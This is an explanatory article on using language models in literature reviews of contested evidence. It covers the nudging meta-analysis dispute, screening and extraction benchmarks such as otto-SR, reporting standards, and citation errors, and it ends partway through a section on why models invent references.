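# Using language models as research collaborators on contested evidence

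## What is a contested body of evidence, and what can a language model do with one?

A contested body of evidence is a set of studies on one question whose results or interpretation informed researchers still dispute. One example is the research on whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. Researchers who work on such questions now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find, sort and summarise studies, and sometimes to reanalyse their data. This appeals to researchers because many literatures have grown larger than anyone can read. But because a contested question has no agreed answer, they can't check the model's answer against a textbook as they could on a settled question, and a fluent summary can favour one side without anyone noticing.

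### Why informed people disagree

The dispute over nudging illustrates most of these causes. A nudge changes how a choice is presented to steer people without forbidding any option, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effect sizes from experiments in 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). This means that people who got the nudge differed on average from those who did not by 43% of a standard deviation.

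Within months, three other teams had reanalysed the same database. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) put the average effect close to zero. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and also got very small averages. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) found the left side of the distribution cut off, as if small and negative results were missing.

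| Analysis of the nudge database | Correction for selective publication | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | none | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues | assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues | assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues | average over many bias models | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | same, most precise estimate per study | 0.11 |
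| Szaszi and colleagues | Andrews–Kasy | −0.01 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | adequately powered studies only, weighted | 0.07 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | trim and fill | 0.08 |

Selective publication is the main source of bias in this kind of evidence. Journals publish striking positive results more readily than null ones, and small studies give noisy estimates, so the small studies that get published tend to be ones in which noise inflated the effect. Correction methods use signs of this bias, such as larger effects in less precise studies, to estimate what the average effect would be without it. These methods rely on different assumptions about the missing studies, because the results of those studies are not available.

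Even the critics interpret their similar numbers differently. Maier and colleagues conclude that no evidence remains that nudges work. Szaszi and colleagues say that nudges may work under conditions the literature has barely identified, and that the average is the wrong thing to argue about when effects vary so much. Maier and colleagues' results are also milder than their title suggests. In their main analysis, the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.95 for no average effect against some average effect, or almost exactly even. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, it fell to 0.31, which is weak evidence that nudges do have an effect.

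A Bayes factor close to 1 barely changes prior beliefs. A reader who began 80% sure that nudges have some average effect should end about 81% sure after the main analysis, and a reader who began at 20% should end at about 21%. They still disagree as much as before, even though both understood the analysis. For nudges that only give people information, the data favour no effect by a factor of about 34, so the first reader should drop to about 11% and the second to under 1%.

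Retracted and discredited work also causes trouble. Collins points out in *How big is the effect of a nudge?* that the database of Mertens and colleagues included studies by Brian Wansink, a food researcher who has had many papers retracted, and a set of honesty experiments that had failed to replicate and whose paper was eventually retracted for fraud. Readers who know this discount the average further, but they couldn't have learned it from the average alone.

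Papers can also share their evidence. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes two papers by economists on nudging, published in 2019 and 2022. The second reused some of the first one's studies, so treating the papers as independent confirmations counts some experiments twice. The second paper put the effect of nudges at 8.7% in academic publications and 1.4% in government-sponsored trials, so a reader's conclusion also depends heavily on which kind of study they regard as typical. Sometimes the extent of the overlap can't be established. *Meta-Analysis of Psychological and Digital Interventions to Enhance Mental Health and Well-Being* combined nine earlier meta-analyses covering about 1,150 primary studies, but lacked the complete study lists needed to calculate the overlap.

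Studies also differ in design and population. *Time Out*, a review of social media use and adolescent mental health, covers 84 studies from 36 countries, with samples ranging from 41 to 154,981 people. Sixty-one of them measured everything at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell whether social media use affects mood or the reverse. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't forget the world outside the lab* that theoretical perspectives and preferences about method shape experiments, so two camps may disagree about what would count as a good test before either has any data.

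### The stages of evidence work

In a systematic review, researchers find, select and appraise all relevant studies by rules they fix in advance. The stages are search, screening, data extraction, appraisal, synthesis and writing. Less formal reviews follow the same stages with looser rules.

Searching means querying databases and following reference lists to find anything that might be relevant to the question. Screening means using titles, abstracts or full texts to decide which studies belong in the review. *Time Out* began with 868 studies, and its reviewers read 126 in full and kept 84.

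In data extraction, the reviewers copy results and study features from papers into a table, which takes some judgement. For *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents*, 24 of 29 studies gave effect sizes, but in different metrics, so the reviewers had to convert them all into correlations before comparing them. In appraisal, reviewers judge how far a study's design and conduct allow a reader to trust its result. Someone should have stopped the fraudulent honesty experiments at this stage.

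Synthesis combines the remaining evidence into an overall answer, by calculation or in prose. The social media meta-analysis pooled 68 outcomes into one positive association, but more than 99% of the variation in results reflected differences between studies rather than chance, so the average doesn't describe any particular study very well. The last step is writing, when the authors choose what to put first. Mertens and colleagues had calculated three estimates, 0.43, 0.31 and 0.08, and they used 0.43 as the headline result.

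A language model can help with every stage of an evidence review. It can suggest search terms, sort abstracts against criteria, fill in the extraction table, comment on a study's design and draft the synthesis. If it can run code, it can also recompute the pooled estimate from shared data. It may do one of these tasks well and another badly. Mistakes in the early stages affect more of the later work, because a study that the search misses won't be appraised or included in the synthesis.

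### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a statistical model that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical parameters, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* (Cruz, 2026) describes the result as pattern continuation, in which the model computes a plausible way to continue the pattern that the user's input starts. Developers then train the model further on instructions with good answers and on people's ratings of its output, which makes it far more useful than it would be with prediction training alone.

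A model that writes from memory generates an author's name and a title the same way it generates any other phrase, without looking them up. A famous paper appears often enough in the training text for the model to cite it correctly, but a citation of an obscure one may blend several papers. An early example was Galactica, a model that Meta trained on scientific text and released in November 2022. Meta took it offline after three days, after researchers had criticised it for inventing papers and sometimes attributing them to real authors (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*). The software also usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try.

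*Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a statistics paper conceived with the help of AI, notes that models learn from published research and have no access to the failed ideas, rejected grants and abandoned notebooks that train a scientist. This gap matters especially for contested questions. What a model has learned about nudging is therefore skewed by the same selective publication that inflated the nudge average, unless its training text also included enough of the critics' papers to offset it.

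When a language model can search, it writes a query, the software runs it and adds text from the results to the model's input, and the model continues from both the question and the retrieved text. It can now cite a page that exists and paraphrase text in its input. It still lacks anything the search missed or a paywall blocked, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that a sentence matches the source it cites.

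A deep research agent is a language model that runs many searches, reads pages and writes a cited report. It typically splits the question into parts, searches on each, and uses what it finds to decide what to search for next. In effect it carries out search, screening, extraction and synthesis in one run. The user sees which sources the agent cited but not necessarily which it left out or why, which a systematic review has to report. Some systems also run experiments. In *Closing the Empirical Loop* (September 2026), developers report that their system, built on frontier language models, designed, ran, analysed and wrote up an online psychology experiment with 288 participants in about 17 hours of running time, not counting data collection.

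### Kinds of error, and what it means to absorb one

Five kinds of error matter for evidence work.

- A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist.
- An unsupported citation is a citation to a real work that does not back the claim beside it.
- An omission leaves out a study, a result or a caveat that would change a reader's judgement of the question.
- An overgeneralisation stretches a finding beyond the people, conditions or measures that the study covered.
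- A one-sided answer presents the case for only one side of a dispute.

Some errors in a model's summary are much easier to catch than others. A reader can catch most fabricated references with a minute's search in a library catalogue, and an unsupported citation by opening the paper. Omissions and one-sided answers are harder to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing. For example, a summary of research on nudging could cite only Maier and colleagues and report their findings accurately. Its references would be real and its claims supported, but its reader would not learn that Szaszi and colleagues looked at the same database and stopped short of saying that nudges fail.

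A researcher absorbs an error, even a small one, when it passes unchecked into their notes, beliefs or publications. Days later, a sentence that a model wrote looks the same in a notes file as one the researcher took from a paper. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) makes the related point that texts entering academic procedures can acquire more standing than the public record of how they came about would justify.

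### The dispute over the word "collaborator"

How much checking a researcher thinks a model's work needs depends partly on what they take the model to be. In Binz and colleagues' article, published in *PNAS* in January 2025, four groups of scientists argued about this and responded to one another.

Schulz and colleagues argue that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. Models make mistakes, but people also err, plagiarise, fabricate and discriminate, and scientific norms already address this by requiring researchers to check what they are given, cite properly, describe their methods and take responsibility. Schulz and colleagues think users are more likely to remember that a model is fallible if they see it as a knowledgeable assistant rather than as software. They worked this way themselves, using GPT-4 (accessed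 in September 2023) to write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes.

Bender and colleagues reject the comparison because, they argue, a language model models the distribution of word forms in text, not the information people get from reading it. Readers are badly placed to judge fluent language, in their view, because they automatically make sense of it. When a model writes a literature review, they say, it produces a claim and then predicts citations that might accompany similar text, so the claim doesn't come from the cited paper. They also argue that a tool, unlike a person, can't learn from its mistakes or answer for them. They would prefer small, interpretable systems, each built and evaluated for one task.

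Schulz and colleagues reply that the "word forms" description leaves out the later training on instructions and human feedback, and they say the output is uninspiring without it. They also think a general tool is better than a collection of specialized ones once you count the time it takes to build and learn each one. They regard checking as part of collaboration, a process of going back and forth over facts and logic.

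The other two groups are friendlier to the technology than Bender and colleagues but agree with them about the word "collaborator". Marelli and colleagues observe that one can question a student's reasons, correct the student and expect improvement, whereas nobody can say why or when a model will err, especially at the edges of knowledge, where it has less text to learn from. Botvinick and Gershman add that accountability belongs to people, and that a genuine collaborator would need attributes of personhood that they do not want to grant. They would reserve choosing problems and understanding results for humans. Schulz and colleagues, by contrast, would use a system to choose topics if it proved good at it.

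Some of this disagreement is over what "collaborator" means. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) uses the word for a model that proposes hypotheses and experiments for humans to validate, which few of the critics would forbid. *Large language models are not the problem* (2026) is by a scientist who uses Claude to stress-test arguments before taking them to colleagues, and who says that none of this enters the analysis. Schulz and colleagues conclude that science needs no new rules because existing duties already cover the use of models. Bender and colleagues reach the same conclusion on the grounds that the bad uses violate existing norms.

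Part of Bender and colleagues' case is out of date. Their account of citation fits a model writing from memory, but a model with search has the source's text in its input when it writes the sentence. It can therefore cite the source faithfully, though it may not, and this doesn't affect the argument about responsibility. Schulz and colleagues' analogy is weak because, although human fallibility does oblige researchers to check, the checks that work on people won't necessarily work on a model. A supervisor who finds a student's first twenty data extractions correct has decent grounds for trusting the next twenty. If Marelli and colleagues are right that a model's errors are hard to anticipate, a correct first batch from a model gives less reason to trust the next. Bender and colleagues noted that no published user study had measured how much effort the checking takes, or how accurately researchers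 do it under pressure.

### Producing more, understanding less

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that treating AI tools as collaborators can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. This is a concern even if the model's output is correct.

Messeri and Crockett's argument starts from the fact that nobody knows much alone. People rely on a community of knowledge, which works only if they can tell whom to trust. Experiments show that people trust AI more when a task seems objective and difficult and when their workload is high, which describes research fairly well. But relying on others' knowledge is known to make people overestimate their own. Online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, with no basis for it. People who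 searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with AI assistance. Messeri and Crockett expect the same of scientists who have AI read a literature for them.

They also describe two illusions that can affect a whole field. Scientists may mistake the questions that AI tools handle well for all the questions worth asking, and they may treat a tool's output as objective when it reflects the standpoints of its developers and those in its training data. The second illusion is more worrying in a contested literature, where a summary that seems neutral can settle a dispute through what it emphasizes. Crockett told Scientific American in *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that if many researchers use the same few models, a single error can spread through the whole system. They argue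 that better models would not remove these risks and that more humanlike ones might increase them.

Messeri and Crockett do not oppose AI in research, and they consider the risk low when scientists use it for work they could do themselves. Their evidence is also indirect. The experiments on inflated understanding tested online participants, web searchers and students, so applying the results to specialists working with a language model is an inference. Messeri and Crockett list whether expertise protects against the illusion as an open question. Cruz, who shares their concern, calls the research on how language models affect thinking "very new and preliminary".

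Others doubt that the problem has much to do with AI. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) that scientists in general believe they understand more than they do, and that models which predict well have always encouraged this. Yu (2026) objects that incomplete understanding is not an illusion if the scientist knows it is incomplete. This objection does not apply to Messeri and Crockett's claim, because they define an illusion as a false belief about one's own understanding. Under that definition, showing that researchers rely on AI is not enough to prove the claim, which also requires comparing what those researchers think they understand with what they can explain.

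Cruz's comparison with the pocket calculator shows what may be new about language models. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic without much loss to collective understanding, because the rules they follow are exact and anyone can look them up. A language model follows no such rules when it summarises a literature. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes a related distinction between a verified finding, which someone has checked is correct, and an understood one, which members of the community can explain, criticise and build on. A model might correctly report that the corrected average for nudging is 0.04. A researcher who copies that into a paper has a true statement about one analysis, but may not know that the same team also got 0.11 from the same data.

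## Which parts of a literature review can a model do well?

In published tests, language models now match or beat human reviewers at screening and data extraction. Results for search are weaker, and results for appraisal are hard to interpret because human reviewers disagree so much with each other. Most of the tests come from medicine, where finished reviews can serve as answer keys, and many were run by the people who built the tool being tested.

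### How to score a screener

Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. A screener with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 95 of the relevant ones and misses 5. It also passes 245 of the 4,900 irrelevant ones, so the reviewers must read 340 papers in full to find the 95 relevant ones.

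Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here. A screener that rejects all 5,000 abstracts gets 4,900 decisions right, so it is 98% accurate, while the useful screener is only 95% accurate.

Chance-corrected agreement deals with this problem by discounting the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. The most common version is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

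Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The useful screener includes 6.8% of abstracts and the answer key includes 2%, so they would agree on about 91.5% of cases by chance. The screener's kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.915) / (1 − 0.915), or about 0.41. The screener that rejects everything has a kappa of exactly 0.

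Rejecting a relevant paper is also a worse mistake than keeping an irrelevant one. Reviewers can throw out an irrelevant paper at the next stage, but nobody looks again at a relevant one that the screener rejected. Reviewers therefore usually accept a lot of false alarms in exchange for high sensitivity.

### Search

Models are bad at finding studies from memory. In 2024, Chelli and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard to reproduce the reference lists of 11 published systematic reviews. The models recalled at most 13.7% of the original references, and many of the references they returned did not exist. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites this test and also reports a much better result for TrialMind, a 2025 system that searches for clinical studies using a language model that *PARIS* does not name. On a benchmark of 100 published reviews containing 2,220 studies, TrialMind's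 searches found between 71% and 83% of the studies, compared with 14% to 23% for human-written baselines.

The studies in the benchmark come from published reviews, so human teams had already found them. The human baselines, whatever they were, therefore can't represent what a professional team achieves with several databases and a hand search of reference lists. A search that finds 71% to 83% of the studies also still misses 17% to 29% of them, which is a lot for a review that is supposed to cover everything.

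Another benchmark, MetaSyn, pairs 442 reviews from Nature Portfolio journals with a fixed collection of about 140,000 PubMed articles. According to *The 52.7% Problem* (2026), a blog post about MetaSyn, retrieval found at most 90.9% of the correct studies. The systems therefore missed at least one in eleven before selection began, even though they only had to search a fixed collection.

Real literatures are harder because much of the material is behind paywalls. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M's medical library, says in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that AI tools give people a false sense of having searched everything, when the tools can't access every database. The article also notes that the same query can return different studies on different days. This is a problem for systematic reviews, because reviewers have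 to report a search that others can repeat.

Gaps in the set of papers a model collects are easy to overlook. Cruz and colleagues built a system of 15 specialised agents that runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and takes a review from question to draft. In their first trial, on AI chatbots and university students' learning, the system collected only one paper from before 2023. A summary of that set would have made it look as if research on educational chatbots began with ChatGPT. The system has to stop after collecting papers and show them to a person, and the improvements chosen at that stage raised the number of earlier studies to 19.

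### Screening

Screening is the stage with the most impressive numbers. Many of them come from otto-SR, a workflow for automating systematic reviews. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues described it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025. Otto-SR uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

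In the screening test, otto-SR sorted 32,357 citations from five published reviews. A study counted as relevant if the original reviewers had kept it after reading the full text. otto-SR had 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level human researchers.

Elicit, a company that sells a research assistant of the same name, claims 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for its own abstract screening, again without independent confirmation. The company puts two human reviewers working together at 98% and 69%. The table applies all of these rates to the 5,000 abstracts from the example above.

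| Screener | Relevant found (of 100) | Irrelevant passed (of 4,900) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 95 | 245 | 95.0% |
| otto-SR | 97 | 103 | 97.9% |
| Human researchers in otto-SR's test | 82 | 93 | 97.8% |
| Elicit, by its own figures | 97 | 343 | 93.1% |
| Two human reviewers, by Elicit's figures | 98 | 1,519 | 69.6% |

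The two pairs come from different tests with different answer keys, so only comparisons within a pair are fair. Even so, the human results differ widely, with 18 relevant studies missed in one test and 2 in the other. The second group also let through about sixteen times as many irrelevant abstracts, which is typical of careful reviewers who keep anything doubtful for a full reading. Whether a model "beats human reviewers" therefore depends a good deal on which humans it is compared with and how cautious they were.

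Other tests are less favorable. Cruz and colleagues cite a preregistered evaluation by Khraisha and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 matched human accuracy on some tasks, but no longer did once the analysis adjusted for chance agreement and the rarity of relevant papers. They also cite Delgado-Chaves and colleagues (2025), who tried 18 language models on three reviews. The models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, and the results depended strongly on the wording of the eligibility criteria. To make selection harder, MetaSyn includes papers that seem to fit but break one of the rules. *The 52.7% Problem* calls current systems "alarmingly unreliable" at choosing the right studies under these conditions.

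The human decisions used to judge a model can also be wrong. *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of methods for establishing causes of death in places without medical certification. Three experts had screened 5,263 records, one expert per record. An open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then screened the same records without access to the experts' decisions. Its decisions differed from theirs on 2,104 records, or 40%. Some of these differences were only over the reason for exclusion, and others came from the experts' mistakes. The model caught 11 of 14 known labelling errors.

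In a later round, experts reviewed 1,346 disagreements one by one and changed the original screening decision in 114. The humans were usually right, but scoring the model against their first decisions would have counted some of its correct answers as errors. A cheap model that is wrong fairly often can still be useful as a second reader, because reviewers can use its disagreements to choose which decisions to recheck.

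None of these tests covers the choice of eligibility criteria, which is often what researchers on a contested question disagree about. A model can very consistently apply a rule that admits only randomised experiments, but high sensitivity doesn't show whether a review of social media and mental health should have that rule.

### Data extraction

Cao and colleagues tested data extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. They built the answer key from the original reviewers' tables after a blinded adjudication. otto-SR extracted 93.1% of the points correctly, and the human researchers 79.7%. In a table of 1,000 values, those rates would mean about 69 errors from otto-SR and 203 from the humans.

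The human result suggests that tables in published reviews are less reliable than readers may assume. But the percentages count every cell equally, so a minor error such as a wrong publication year counts as much as a wrong sign on an effect size, which can turn evidence against a treatment into evidence for it. A reviewer would therefore want to know which cells were wrong as well as how many.

In a 2025 study by Mahmoudi and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, language models extracted explicitly stated information well but were substantially less accurate on subjective items that need interpretation in context. For example, a sample size usually appears in the paper as a number next to the word "participants", so the model only has to find and copy it, and a checker can confirm it in seconds. Whether a control group received "usual care" is harder to extract, because it may depend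 on details in three different paragraphs and on the review team's definition of usual care, which may not be in the paper at all.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that existing datasets from systematic reviews typically record the experts' final decisions but not their reasoning or disagreements. A model trained on such data can learn which papers reviewers kept, but it learns little about how they handled ambiguous ones.

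Many numerical items need judgement too. The nudge database held more than twice as many effect sizes as publications, so someone had to decide which results in each paper to record. That choice matters, since Maier and colleagues' average changed when they kept only one estimate per study. In an extraction test with one correct value per cell, someone has already made these decisions.

Extraction can also fail when the information is missing. In *SLIDERS*, Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026) built a system that cuts long documents into passages and has a language model fill in a table from each one. They found that when a passage contained nothing relevant to a column, the model might invent a plausible value because the output format required an entry. Their system therefore first checks whether the passage contains any relevant evidence, and runs the extraction only if it does. A reviewer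 using an ordinary chatbot can get part of the benefit by allowing "not reported" as an answer and requiring a supporting quotation for every value.

### Appraisal

In medicine, appraisal usually means completing a standard form on a study's risk of bias. RoB 2 is for randomised trials, the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies, and QUADAS-2 for studies of diagnostic tests. Reviewers answer questions about each part of the study, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what happened to those who dropped out, and then rate the risk.

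Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Honghao Lai's team in which language models matched experts' ratings on 84.5% to 89.5% of the individual domains across 30 trials. otto-SR was tested on a larger set of 345 studies from 12 reviews. Its agreement with the adjudicated ratings was 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for Newcastle-Ottawa and 0.74 for QUADAS-2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These last three figures are values of Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Kappa can fall towards zero when almost every case is in the same category, even if the raters agree nearly all the time. Gwet's coefficient avoids that problem but has the opposite weakness. In its simplest two-category form, it gives the screener that rejects all 5,000 abstracts a score of 0.98. If most of the trials in a sample have the same rating, a system that always gave that rating could also score close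 to 1. To rule this out, we would want to know how many of the high-risk studies the system caught.

A deeper problem is that experts don't agree on the right ratings. When Minozzi and colleagues (2020) had experienced reviewers apply RoB 2 independently, the kappa for the overall judgement was 0.16, barely better than chance. If a model's rating differs from one reviewer's, the model may have made a mistake, or it may have given the same rating as another reviewer would. Adjudication gives the test a single answer for each study, but that answer is still an opinion, and another panel might have given a different one.

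On contested questions, researchers often disagree about which studies are sound. Those who distrust every study that relies on teenagers' own estimates of their screen time will not change their minds because a model rated one of those studies as sound. A model can usefully apply one appraisal form consistently to 80 studies and quote the passage behind each answer, so that people can see where they disagree with it.

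### otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews

In the most ambitious part of the otto-SR work, Cao and colleagues used the system to reproduce and update the primary analyses in a whole issue of reviews by Cochrane, a leading organisation for medical evidence synthesis. The issue contained 12 reviews, with 146,276 citations. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, and it found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had included 64. With the new data, two of the 12 reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it.

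This is a strong result for a model working with human reviewers. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the new meta-analyses used data that had gone through this check. Cao presented the work under the same title at a conference in May 2026. His summary left out the human check and described "superhuman performance", with about 12 work-years of reviewing done in two days. Neither claim appears in the abstract of the revised preprint. That abstract is also narrower in scope than the original of June 2025, which Price (2025) reprinted under the preprint's title. The original described a workflow running "from initial search to analysis", whereas the revised abstract reports validation only for screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, and omits search, the stage where tools have shown the least success.

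The comparison of 114 studies with 64 also gives otto-SR an advantage, because updating a review brings in papers that came out after the original search. Some of the 50 extra studies were probably not yet available to the original reviewers.

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR had still not been released to the public as of 2026, and the librarian who compiled the page could not get access to assess it in July 2025. In a presentation published by the National Academies, Cochrane staff gave otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, the joint guidance on responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis, but that score does not measure accuracy. Cochrane also plans to compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated work inside its ongoing reviews, which would be a much better test because no answer key exists in advance. Ella Flemyng,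 Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told The New Republic that the evidence did not yet support a blanket roll-out of any of these tools.

### How often anyone tests the tools

Many review tools get less scrutiny than otto-SR. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating literature reviews, published up to June 2025. Among papers since 2023 that used software products, 38.0% reported no evaluation of how well the automation worked. The figure was 9.3% for papers using language models and 13.6% for those using older machine-learning methods.

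Zabaleta and Lin also grouped the papers by how complicated the method was. Where an off-the-shelf product was the only automation, 44.4% of papers reported no evaluation. This fell to 13.4% for papers that only prompted a language model, 1.7% for more engineered workflows and zero for those with retrieval, fine-tuning or agents. Part of the explanation is harmless, since people who build a new system write a paper to show that it works, whereas people who buy a tool write about something else, and the vendor may have tested the product elsewhere. But the tools a working researcher is most likely to pick up still come with the least published evidence.

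Of 118 language-model papers with a purely positive overall verdict, 52% still reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its intended role required. For example, a tool can save a reviewer weeks of work and still be unfit to exclude studies unsupervised.

Existing tests can make a model look better than it is. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), examined 229 studies that had tried language models on 440 review tasks. They looked for a basic safeguard, setting aside the test data before adjusting the prompt. Without it, developers may keep rewording the prompt until the model does well on those papers, and the final score will overstate how well it does on new ones. Researchers reported doing this for only one of the 440 tasks. They may have done it for others without saying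 so, but readers can't tell. Cao co-authored the survey, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

Zabaleta and Lin's response is a reporting framework, also called PRISMA-LLM, which supplements PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. It has three layers:

- a 16-item checklist, covering such things as the model and version, the prompts, what proportion of outputs a person checked, and the errors found
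- five levels of technical disclosure, from off-the-shelf software to systems of several agents
- a rule that asks for stronger validation whenever the output could change which studies enter the review or what it concludes

The framework includes the third layer because a more complex system is not always riskier. A simple product that excludes papers without human oversight can do more harm than an elaborate system of agents that drafts text for the authors to check. The framework is still a proposal. The PRISMA organisation has not endorsed it, and Zabaleta and Lin have not yet tested it with users.

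### Counting opinions on high-temperature superconductivity

The stages so far can have an answer key, though it may be disputed. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, used a language model to map what physicists have believed about high-temperature superconductivity, a task with no answer key.

A superconductor carries current without resistance below a certain temperature. In conventional ones, vibrations of the crystal lattice bind electrons into pairs (electron–phonon coupling). In the late 1980s physicists discovered copper-based materials, the cuprates, that superconduct at temperatures this coupling can't explain, and have argued about the mechanism ever since.

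Cheng and colleagues began with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited 10% from each year, nearly 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) for each mechanism, guided by about 25 expert-labelled examples. Only 5,446 papers, or 30%, scored above zero for any mechanism. The best-supported mechanisms were antiferromagnetic fluctuations, electron–phonon coupling, and direct interactions between electrons. Support varied widely between families of materials.

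To test how stable the scores were, Cheng and colleagues rescored 50 randomly chosen papers under different conditions. They reworded the prompt, reworded the abstracts, changed the amount of randomness in the output (using gpt-4.1-mini), and tried other OpenAI models, including gpt-4.1, o4-mini and gpt-5.4. The ranking of the mechanisms and the overall distribution of scores barely changed, though switching models made the most difference.

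This consistency is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If 30% of all the papers score above zero, a random sample of 50 should contain only about 15 that do, and it is easy to be consistent about the other 35. All the models also came from one company, so they may share the same misreadings. Stability shows that the scores don't depend on small differences in wording, but not that a physicist reading the same abstract would give the same score.

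Cheng and colleagues' own reweighting shows how much the map depends on what one counts. They multiplied each paper's score by its citations and by a factor that favours newer research techniques:

O* = Z · O · C · (average over the paper's techniques of e^(−0.05(2026 − t)))

O is the original score, C is the number of citations, t is the year a technique was introduced, and Z is a constant that keeps the totals comparable. Under this formula, a technique from 2016 counts about four and a half times as much as one from 1986. The consensus then shifted, and in the cuprates, for example, support moved towards an explanation based on charge density waves.

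More oddly, the weighting reduced support for electron–phonon coupling in elemental superconductors such as lead, which the conventional theory explains best. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting may bring out emerging reinterpretations. A more mundane explanation is that physicists settled the question decades ago with older techniques, which the formula discounts. A well-established result can therefore lose support in such a count because nobody needs to prove it again.

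Cheng and colleagues say that their map can't settle the dispute and that even they could hardly reach complete consensus among themselves. They write that scientific truth depends on consistency with established facts and not on "frequency or visibility in the literature". Their method doesn't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that attack it, and it doesn't fully separate an author's findings from the author's interpretation. Papers also can't be counted as independent votes, because a cheap, common measurement that fits several mechanisms will lead to far more papers than a difficult one that could rule some of them out.

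A count of superconductivity papers in 1985 would have put electron–phonon coupling far ahead and given no indication of the cuprates. Counting papers on nudging can also mislead, because of selective publication. A model that scored those papers for support would presumably find that most favour nudging, even if it read every one correctly.

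## Are the sources it cites real, and do they support its claims?

Models that can search the web now mostly cite real pages, but those pages often don't support the sentences that cite them. Models that write from memory still invent references, especially on obscure subjects. The few tests on retracted papers suggest that models rarely recognise a retraction from memory.

### One claim, three tests

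A citation is good evidence only if the cited work exists, it supports the claim, and nobody has since retracted or discredited it. Each condition needs a separate check.

In March 2023, *Nature* published a paper reporting a superconductor that works at room temperature, made of lutetium, hydrogen and a little nitrogen. A model might cite it as evidence that physicists have made such a superconductor. If the model gives the right authors and title, the citation passes the first test, that the source is real. A reader can confirm this on the journal's website in a few seconds.

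Whether a source supports a claim depends on the claim's exact wording. The paper reported superconductivity at about 21°C, but under roughly 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. It doesn't support a claim that the material superconducts in everyday conditions, even though the topic, material and temperature are correct. The claim would need to give both the temperature and the pressure.

Even the careful sentence fails the third test, because *Nature* retracted the paper in November 2023. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) quotes the retraction notice, according to which the paper inaccurately described where the materials came from, what measurements the team made and how it processed the data. Someone could check the sentence against an old copy of the paper and find nothing wrong.

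### Why models invent references

A language model learns the format of references much more easily than their contents, because its training text contains huge numbers of references but may give the details of any one paper only a few times. If the model has learned those details poorly, the most probable next words are ones that would suit many papers on the subject, such as a surname common in the field or a journal that publishes this kind of work, so the resulting reference looks right.

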